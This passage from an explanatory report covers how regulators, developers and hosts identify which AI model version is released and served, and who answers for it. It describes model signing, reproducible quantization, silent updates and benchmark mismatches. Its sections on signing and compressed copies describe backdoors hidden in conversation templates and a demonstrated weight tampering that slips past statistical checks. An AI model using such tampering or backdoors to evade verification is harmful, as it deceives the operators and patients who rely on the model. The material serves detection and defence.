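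Because the Code is voluntary, a company can comply with the AI Act by other means. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain the form. The law does require all providers to publish one document, a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has a field for a versioned model name, so an outsider may find a more precise identifier there than in the model's safety report.

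### Officers, public servants and filing numbers

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to send the state's Attorney General a compliance statement each year, and another within 30 days of first releasing a covered model. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have had to sign each statement.

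The bill also required a description of how that officer had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed and the tests that supported the statement. That description would have recorded much of what outsiders couldn't learn about OpenAI's GPT-4o update. An investigator could have asked whether the officer had read the testers' doubts or only a summary of good results. But the statement would have concerned compliance with the bill's rules on very severe harms, so it might not have covered sycophancy.

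Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered models based on their cost and size, with too little regard for how people used them. His veto is therefore poor evidence that requiring an officer's signature is unworkable, although companies had lobbied hard against the bill as a whole. SB 53 kept a size threshold and dropped the signature.

The UK government links its own algorithms to a responsible official. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. This is mandatory for central departments, with exemptions for matters such as national security. Each record identifies the organisation, the team, the senior responsible owner and any outside supplier, and has fields for the model's name and version.

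These records usually identify the owner by job title, such as deputy director. They put a version and an accountable office in the same public document, which none of the American laws requires. But they describe the department's tool, and the department may know little about a supplier's model beyond its name. Nobody signs the record, and a reader has no technical way to check that the listed version is the one in use.

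In China, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists showing each service, the company that filed, the filing number and the date. A live service must display the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

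Baidu's chatbot, for example, received the number Beijing-WenXinYiYan-20230821, made up of the place, the product's Chinese name and a date. A user can start with the product and find the company responsible for it, which is harder with a report on a developer's website if a host has renamed the model. But no part of the number would change with each new snapshot, so it identifies the filing much better than the weights. The public lists do not name an approving official.

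The EU's rules for medicines are much stricter about identifying both the version and the person responsible for it. A manufacturer must have a qualified person, with a relevant degree and practical experience, who certifies every batch in a register before it goes on sale. The packet carries the batch number, so a doctor who suspects a bad batch can report which one the patient took, and an inspector can find out who certified it. Authorities can suspend a qualified person who neglects these duties. An AI developer could appoint someone to certify each snapshot in the same way, and even a company that releases several a month would have far fewer to certify than a drug factory has batches. The analogy is weaker after release, because a batch of tablets keeps its composition until it degrades, while a provider can change a model's filters or system prompt at any time. The certifier would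 therefore have to cover the whole served system and sign again when it changed.

| Record | Status in December 2026 | What identifies the version | Whom it names | Who signs | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | In force | Release date | The developer, through its website and a contact route | Nobody | The public, with redactions |
| New York transparency report | From 1 January 2027 | Release date | As in California | Nobody | The public, with redactions |
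| Illinois transparency report | From 1 January 2027, on the statute's wording | Release date | As in California | Nobody | The public, with redactions |
| New York and Illinois disclosure statements | From 1 January 2027 | Nothing | The company, its larger owners and three contacts | No signature among the listed fields | State officials; the public gets a list of filers |
| EU declaration of conformity | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Name, type and an unambiguous reference | The provider and the signatory, with their function | A person on the provider's behalf | Authorities; the public too, if a copy is in the open database |
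| EU model documentation form | In use; voluntary | Unique name and version list, with a hash or web address where available | The provider | Nobody | Regulators on request; downstream companies in part |
| SB 1047 compliance statement | Vetoed in 2024 | The covered model | The developer and the signing officer | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | The Attorney General |
| UK algorithm record | In use | Model name and version | The public body and a senior responsible owner, usually by job title | Nobody | The public |
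| Chinese filing | In use | Service name, filing number and date | The company that filed | No signatory in the public list | The public, for the list |

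## Signing model files, and the copies a signature does not cover

A published hash, such as the one the EU's model documentation form suggests, still needs somebody to vouch for it, and some developers now do so with digital signatures. NVIDIA and IBM use OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published in June 2025.

### How a developer signs a model

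A model usually consists of several files. Besides the weights, there are settings, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and often a template for laying out a conversation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers them all:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
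3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. A user's program later checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

If developers signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one version with the tokenizer from another, and every file would still pass. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason to sign the list. Hashing the files individually is still useful because, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, computers can hash them in parallel and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

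Suppose that Calder signs the files of Calder-7, and that someone later edits the conversation template on a download site, adding an instruction to keep medication lists short. A user who checks the download would get this result (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | Hash in Calder's manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 8f2c…a1 | 8f2c…a1 | Yes |
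| Weights, part 2 | 03d7…9e | 03d7…9e | Yes |
| Tokenizer | b64a…50 | b64a…50 | Yes |
| Conversation template | 5be0…7d | c914…02 | No |

The check fails because of the last row, even though the weights are unchanged. The attacker could put the new hash into the manifest, but then Calder's signature would no longer match it. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid, so the user has to specify whose signature to expect.

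Attacks of this kind are realistic. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites two demonstrations of backdoors in conversation templates that leave the weights untouched. A hash of the weights alone would miss these backdoors. Red Hat demonstrates the signature check on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B. When config.json, a small settings file, is deleted after signing, the program reports a signature mismatch.

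### Linking the key to an identity

A public key is just a long number, so users need a way to know whose it is. A company can publish a certificate that links the key to its name, but anyone who steals the matching private key can sign files as the company until somebody notices the theft. Sigstore, an open-source project with a free public signing service, reduces this risk by using each key only briefly.

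Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes how signing works. To sign Calder-7, an engineer at Calder would first log in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. The signing program would create a new pair of keys and send the public one to Sigstore with proof of the login. Sigstore would return a short-lived certificate linking that key to the engineer's account. The program would then sign the manifest and send the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that adds a signed timestamp. Even years after the certificate expired, users could confirm that the engineer signed while it was valid.

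Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* compares the Rekor log to a bulletin board where anyone can post and nobody can remove a post. Rekor makes removal detectable by hashing the entries, combining the hashes in pairs, and repeating this until a single hash remains. If someone removed or altered an old entry, the final hash would change, and anyone who had saved the earlier hash could detect the change. A user can also confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the rest. In a log of a million entries, this takes about 20 other hashes.

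The log can help a company catch unauthorized releases by its own staff. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. The insider can't hide the signature, because it appears in the log, but the company has to watch the log for its own name to notice it. Sigstore's *Security model* also warns that if no outsiders monitor the logs, misconduct by the services that run them might go undetected.

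A public log could also make it possible to detect changes to internal sign-off records, which companies rarely publish. On release day, Calder could log a hash of its record, including the testers' doubts, and keep the text private. If a court later demanded the record, Calder could prove that nobody had changed it since that day. Such proof would have made OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update more convincing.

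### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A badge marks the signed models, and anyone can check the signatures with NVIDIA's public certificate. NVIDIA signs each version just before publication. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training as well, because an insider could otherwise alter the files before anyone signs them.

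NVIDIA illustrates the badge with the catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1. A customer who verifies the model's files learns that NVIDIA published them, but has to trust NVIDIA that they contain the model Meta trained.

IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models that it publishes on Hugging Face, and its *Granite* page advertises signing for the newer 4.1 series. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to expect a signature from Granite.Preview@ibm.com, an account authenticated by IBM's own login service. The address seems to be a shared mailbox. The signature ties the files to IBM reasonably well, but an outsider can't tell who used the account or who approved the release. IBM still calls the feature experimental.

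Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has prototyped a method that requires less work from developers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the site signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. The same method would help with the copied Gemma card on Hugging Face, since the signature would identify AEDXX as the uploader whatever the card said about Google.

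A site that signs models at upload will sign whatever it receives. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that model-sharing sites give no indication that an upload matches what its developer meant to train. Only a signature made earlier in the process would provide that indication.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million models on Hugging Face, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many are signed, so it is hard to say how common signing has become. IBM's example shows that developers can sign models there, but it doesn't show how many do.

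Signatures also protect only the people who check them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that developers sign models but that checking the signatures when a model goes into service is still manual. Kliukovkin works on KServe, open-source software for running models on clusters of computers. These clusters can refuse to start a program that lacks a valid signature, but KServe usually downloads the weights after this check, from an address whose contents can change. If someone replaces the files at that address, the cluster will run the replacements.

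Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check the files as it downloads them. In tests, hashing them as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate check afterwards added as much as 53%. The KServe community was still reviewing the design in July 2026.

An operator could then require one exact hash or accept any files signed by an approved identity. A hospital that has tested one version should require that version's hash, because Calder's signature would also be valid on a later version that the hospital had not tested.

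### Attaching claims to a hash

An OMS signature can cover the model card along with the weights. On Hugging Face, the card is the README.md file in the model's repository, and IBM's instructions exclude only Git's own files from the check. A valid signature should therefore show that IBM published that card with those weights. This comes close to a release certificate, because it ties a version and a set of claims to a company in a way outsiders can check. But it doesn't show that the test results on the card came from those weights.

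A developer can be more precise with an attestation, a signed statement about the files with a particular hash. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three types of claim:

- **Integrity:** the model has this hash.
- **Provenance:** the signer made it by this process, from these inputs.
- **Property:** it has some other quality, such as a score on a particular test.

Calder could sign a statement that the weights with a specific hash scored 96% at extracting drug names. Millrace's compressed copy has a different hash, so the statement would not apply to it. Other parties, such as a hospital group that tested Calder-7, could also sign and publish their own results for the same hash without Calder's permission.

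*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that would require claims about a model's training and release before the model enters a company's trusted systems. The training claims would cover the data, code, software environment, settings and hardware. The release claims would cover the file format, any code that comes with the model, the results of security scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs. The checkpoint would allow, quarantine or block each model and record the reason.

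In their example, a team downloads a model in a format that can run hidden code when a program loads it, and the release claims don't identify a signer. The checkpoint quarantines the model and reports what is missing, such as a signature or a safer file format. With a similar rule, Millrace could have refused to serve any copy that lacked test results for that copy's hash. The hospital couldn't have enforced that rule itself, because it only sends requests to Millrace and never receives the files.

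The proposal is a short position paper. Tan and colleagues plan to test the checkpoint on known attacks but report no results yet, and they acknowledge that a subtle backdoor could pass all its checks. A developer could also fill in every field truthfully and still have a poor model.

An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a model, including its datasets, code and any earlier model it came from. Software companies use similar lists to find every product that contains a faulty component. If Calder discovered that one of its datasets had the wrong names for some drugs, it could use its bills of materials to find which models were trained on that dataset.

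Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that the two main formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, do not cryptographically link a model's parts to the statements about them. Their own format, also called TAIBOM, includes a signature and version for each dataset, program, settings file and set of weights, and records which produced which. An investigator could use these records to trace the weights back to the data.

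The TAIBOM paper compares its format with the older formats and with model cards on four tasks, such as detecting tampering, and rates TAIBOM best on all of them. This seems somewhat harsh on CycloneDX, which the paper acknowledges can store hashes. Tan and colleagues get much of the same benefit by bundling a CycloneDX list with Sigstore signatures.

A signature shows only which key signed which bytes, so the signatures on these records don't show whether the claims are true. Proving that a test took place requires other methods.

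Signing a model also does not mean accepting liability for it. The Coalition for Secure AI overstates the protection signing gives when it writes that it makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. Calder could use its signature to show that someone else had altered the files. But if the files were unaltered, the signature would be good evidence that Calder had published the ones that failed.

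### Compressed copies

Many people who run models on their own computers never use the files the developer signed. They download a smaller, quantized copy, usually made by a third party. Many of these copies are in GGUF, the format used by the free program llama.cpp.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that contained no suitable weights. For each of the remaining 198, they asked whether outsiders had enough information to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file, which would let them confirm that nobody had made a hidden change during compression. Volunteers already do this for ordinary software, and can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system.

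None of the 198 repositories recorded enough. The original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available for 148, although this may be an overestimate because the parent model's weights counted as the original weights for fine-tuned models. Nineteen model cards listed the llama.cpp release the publisher had used. No card or file recorded the compiler, the type of processor or the floating-point settings, which together make up most of the build environment.

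The score is zero partly because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. Publishers could have put the details in the model card, but none did. The score therefore measures what publishers disclose, and it may still be possible to rebuild some of the files by guesswork.

To find out, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories: a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each of four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Using only the information on the cards, which left out two settings, they could reproduce just one file, the 8-bit copy of the largest model.

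The first was the recipe. A label such as "4-bit" describes most of a file, but in three of the models the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision without saying so on the card. Liu and Tsai could read these choices from the finished file.

The second was floating-point contraction. To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both steps together and round once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 with two roundings and 0.0088 with one. Compression software chooses a scale for each small block of weights by comparing many such results. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference in rounding can change which one the software picks, and so change the stored file.

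With both settings supplied, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of the eight files on x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, and five on arm64 processors, which recent Macs use:

| Model | 4-bit copy, x86 | 4-bit copy, arm64 | 8-bit copy, x86 | 8-bit copy, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
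| Qwen2.5 7B | No | No | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means all the stored weights matched bit for bit. Liu and Tsai compared weights rather than whole files because the compression program also writes details such as local file paths into the files. The two failures in the 8-bit arm64 column are almost trivial, since the only differences were in blocks of zeros that the processors encode differently. The failure on the 7B model is more serious. An older release of llama.cpp had tailored the program to the publisher's processor, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the result.

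The trial shows that a few extra details can make a file checkable, but all four repositories came from one publisher who discloses more than most. Liu and Tsai also had to use the publisher's own calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. When they tried to recreate the smallest model's calibration file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. Compressing the model with the recreated file changed 141 of its 335 tensors (blocks of data). A publisher who wants others to check a copy therefore has to share the exact calibration file and record its hash.

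### Why the compressor's signature is not enough

Millrace could sign its 4-bit copy of Calder-7. The hospital would then know that the copy came from Millrace, but not that Millrace had made it faithfully from Calder's weights. If a Millrace employee had changed some of the weights during compression, the signature would still be valid. Calder's signature wouldn't reveal the change either, because it covers different files.

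To check the copy, someone has to compress Calder's weights again and compare the results. This is simple if every honest attempt gives the same file, since any difference would then be evidence of tampering. If honest attempts can differ, a mismatch could come from tampering or rounding. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could hide about two million small, randomly placed changes among the differences that honest attempts produce.

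Far fewer changes can do harm if an attacker chooses them carefully. Liu and Tsai slightly altered a model's numbers for a single word and made it complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All three of their statistical tests missed the change, though an exact comparison would have caught it. The method failed on a simple arithmetic question, but the first result shows that checking that a copy is roughly right is not enough to rule out tampering.

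They propose that whoever compresses a model sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment, and other parts such as the tokenizer. Independent groups would repeat the compression and publish whether they got the same result, so that a hospital could check. Sharif's draft standard for compressed models already includes hashes of the original, the copy and the compression program. But someone with a different computer can't learn from the program's hash how to build an equivalent program.

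An easy partial solution is to turn off floating-point contraction. In one of Liu and Tsai's tests, this made each of the four formats come out identical on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. A developer had proposed making this the default in llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp, which compresses models on ordinary processors. Some other methods run on graphics chips and may not give repeatable results at all, so this solution might not work for a host like Millrace.

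Even a perfect rebuild would show only that Millrace had compressed Calder-7 as described, not whether the compressed model still recognised the names of blood thinners. It would also fail to detect an attack in which the original developer prepares weights that behave normally until somebody compresses them, because the compression would still match its description.

### Checking only a sample

Rebuilding a large model takes time, so one might check a random sample of its blocks instead. Suppose a file has N blocks, of which someone has altered m. The chance that one random check misses them all is 1 − m/N, and the chance that k checks miss them is at most (1 − m/N)^k, which is no more than e^(−km/N). For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block, this has to fall to 0.05, so it is enough to make

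k = (N/m) × ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 × N/m

checks. If someone has altered 1,000 blocks out of 1,000,000, that comes to 2,996 checks, or about 0.3% of the file. The number rises quickly when there are fewer altered blocks:

| Altered blocks out of 1,000,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 100 | About 29,500 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

(The lower rows use the exact formula, which gives slightly smaller numbers because nobody checks the same block twice.)

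Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread damage but bad at detecting a targeted change like the one that made the model answer "hot". It also saves less work than it seems to, because to check a block, the verifier needs the matching part of the original weights and proof that it is genuine. If the developer has published only one hash for the whole file, the verifier has to download the whole file to get that proof, which is about 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. Liu and Tsai sensibly prefer a full rebuild wherever one is possible.

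### Who answers for a modified model

The Coalition for Secure AI treats anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model as a new producer, who should sign the result. If each producer also records the hash of the model they started from, an investigator can trace a copy to the original and see who changed it at each step. That history does not establish who is legally responsible for the result.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Its duties cover only the modification. Orrick's example reflects this threshold. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the EU's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable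 ones, and a third of 10²³ for others. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the AI Act and do not bind the courts.

Few ordinary modifications come close to the limit. Suppose Calder-7 has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so the model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and the limit is 2.1 × 10²⁴. A company that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of clinical letters would use about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the limit. The company would have to fine-tune on about five trillion tokens to reach the limit and become the provider.

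A numerical test is predictable, and it spares thousands of small developers paperwork meant for large companies. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a modification matters, because a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's trained refusals. As with Millrace's compression, Calder would remain the provider of its original model, but nobody would have to document the modified version as a general-purpose model.

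The EU's rules for high-risk systems partly fill this gap because they don't depend on how much computation went into training. The Act lists triaging emergency patients as a high-risk use. If the company sold its fine-tuned model under its own name for that purpose, it would have to sign a declaration of conformity for the system once the rules start to apply. It would also need to repeat the drug-name test on the new weights before signing.

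## Whether the model being served is the one described

Hashes and signatures help people who have a model's files. A hospital that uses a model over the internet knows it only by name, and the company that runs the service can change almost everything else without changing the name.

### How a model changes under a fixed name

A provider can simply point an alias to a new model. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases under the name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and December 2025, and an eleventh in April 2026:

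| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 Flash |

Some of these models differed greatly. The June 2024 release scored 71% on a set of mathematics problems, up from 55% for the one before it. V3.1-Terminus was served for only a week, so researchers who spent the second half of September 2025 testing deepseek-chat could have tested three models and reported the results under one name.

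DeepSeek scheduled the name to end on 24 July 2026. Customers could move to deepseek-v4-flash, which isn't a fixed version, though it looks more like one. On 31 July DeepSeek started using that name for a model with further training. On 10 September it began sending requests for that name to a newer model, V4.1 Flash, which can also process images.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves for users, without public disclosure that links it to a named version and a date. DeepSeek announced its changes, so they were not silent. A careful customer who knew when a request was sent could usually work out which model had answered it. However, the log entry that introduced DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 tells customers that they can use R1's name to call DeepSeek-V3, which is presumably a mistake.

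What customers are served can also change while the alias stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Routing errors of this kind can send a request to a badly configured server while the customer sees the usual model name.

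System prompts can change too. In three incidents in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X got a modified system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. In incidents like these, a company could be wrong about what it was serving even if it certified it honestly.

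A model can also differ between the companies that offer it. Abraham and Bucknall give several examples:

- Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to GPT-5 by default, which OpenAI's own service does not.
- Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses.
- Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

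An investigator would therefore need the host's name and the date as well as the model's name.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, notice before a model's retirement, and links between safety tests and versions. Another four questions apply only to the seven hosts they scored.

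One author did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. The other author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies. Where every company got zero on a question, the authors searched for counterexamples. This is a reasonable safeguard, though a second independent scorer might have judged some of the closer cases differently.

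The mean score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI came first with 23 points. Meta came last with 8, partly because its service had a waiting list for some of the study and was hard to inspect. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so it earned 62.9% of the points available to it, slightly more than OpenAI's 62.2%.

The totals are a poor guide to whether outsiders can identify a model. A company could earn up to three points for giving long notice before it retires a model, but only one for letting outsiders match a served model to its safety tests. The counts for individual questions are more useful:

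| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| A change log | 8 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Log entries on how existing models' behaviour changed | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
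| Log entries on changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| The tested snapshot's name in the safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
| The snapshot that its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |
| A usage policy for a specific version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to the right safety tests | 0 of 9 |

The count is "3 or 4" because the paper's text gives four companies, followed by a code that means three, and none of its tables includes the count. The difference doesn't affect the main finding that companies announce new models much more reliably than they report changes to existing ones.

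Anthropic earned the partial credit for naming the tested snapshot. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and customers can call that snapshot by a fixed name. But some scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

The scorecard measures only what companies disclose, so a company could score zero even if it served the right model and kept excellent internal records.

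### From GPT-5's system card to the API

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a safety score in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 applies to the model that a customer is using. The auditor would have to:

1. find the score in the card, which lists it under gpt-5-thinking or gpt-5-main;
2. find the name that the customer's software calls, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07;
3. find a statement that the two names refer to the same snapshot;
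4. confirm that the service is really running that snapshot, with the system prompt and filters that OpenAI tested.

The auditor cannot complete step 3 because the card contains no such statement. The snapshot is dated the same month as the card, so the auditor might guess that they belong together, but would still have to choose between the card's two names. OpenAI could fix this by adding a line to the card.

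Step 4 is much harder. Each API response includes the model's name, but OpenAI fills it in and outsiders can't check it. OpenAI's usage policies also cover its whole service, so the auditor can't tell which edition applied to the model OpenAI tested.

### What a host's hash can confirm

Replicate's content hashes may not get an evaluator past step 4 if the evaluator sees only the model's answers. The evaluator has to trust the hash that Replicate reports, which could stay the same even if the company placed a filter in front of the model.

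To rule out a substitution, the evaluator needs evidence that doesn't come from the host. For an open model, the evaluator could obtain the deployed files, recompute the hash, run the files on another computer and compare the answers with those from the service. That would be good evidence, but it wouldn't prove what the service runs for other customers. If the model's owner keeps the files private, the evaluator can't do any of this.

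The hash is still worth recording because it commits the host to one exact set of files. If a court later obtained the files the host had used, an expert could check whether they matched the hash. Replicate gets little credit for this on the scorecard. It got three points out of four, the same as Azure and Bedrock, because one question scores content hashes and other fixed identifiers equally.

### Two models that differed from their test versions

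Sometimes a published test result comes from a different model than the one released, even at launch. Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, but attributed the score to an "experimental chat version".

The experimental Llama 4 model that ranked second on LMArena was not the one people could download. When LMArena tested the released model, it ranked 32nd. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. They showed that the experimental model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's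 *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The drop in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the site had almost the same score. Meta also had a partial defence, since the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But a developer choosing a model to download would reasonably have assumed that the advertised score applied to the downloadable version.

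Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports these remarks and adds that LeCun had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama. He may have been repeating what colleagues had said.

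Early users had trouble working out why the released model's quality was uneven. When they complained, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said that hosts needed several days to set it up properly, which may well have been true of some hosts. A poor answer could have been the fault of the model or the host's settings, and users couldn't tell which from the LMArena score because it came from a third source.

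Companies can also test many versions and advertise the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 43 private Meta models by crawling the site, 27 on the overall leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

The site, now called Arena, has tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if it finds a difference. Companies can still test several versions anonymously, but after a release Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. The new votes are probably the better safeguard because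 they measure the released model and don't rely on the company's word.

OpenAI's o3 is a more innocent example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested.

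ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On high, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and products and added the ability to process images. It said that customers would get less computation than the earlier model had used, and that it had trained the earlier model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

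Nobody appears to have hidden anything. ARC Prize published the computing limits in December and added a notice to the original post when OpenAI released the new model. But the original post called the tested model "o3", and only the later analysis used the name "o3-preview". A report that accurately quoted "o3: 87.5%" in December would therefore have been misleading by April. A snapshot identifier beside the score would have prevented this.

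### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

An outsider who can't inspect the files can compare the service's answers with those of a known copy of the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two honest copies will answer differently. The comparison therefore needs many answers and a statistical test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a reference model P and a service Q, it is

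MMD = (average similarity of two answers from P) + (average similarity of two answers from Q) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each).

They measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (or character). Suppose that two reference answers match at 30% of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 34%, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 25%. The MMD is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. If both sets of answers came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

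The tester then has to decide whether 0.14 could be due to chance. One way is to shuffle all the answers, split them into two random groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating the whole process perhaps a thousand times. If only four of the shuffles give 0.14 or more, the probability of getting such a large value by chance is about 0.4%.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it usually detected when Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked a model. It often detected a small amount of fine-tuning, even when they had fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about 75% of the time. This is a weakness because a host that wanted to save money might well choose a smaller model from the same family.

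Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one of four Llama models on one of nine hosts. They accepted an endpoint if its answers matched Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed:

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
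| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

At the error rate they chose, chance alone would produce about 0.3 failures among 31 endpoints that all served the model as described, so most of these differences must be real. Percy Liang, one of the authors, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The authors disclose this connection and say that no host saw the results before publication. They also released their code and data, so others can check the result.

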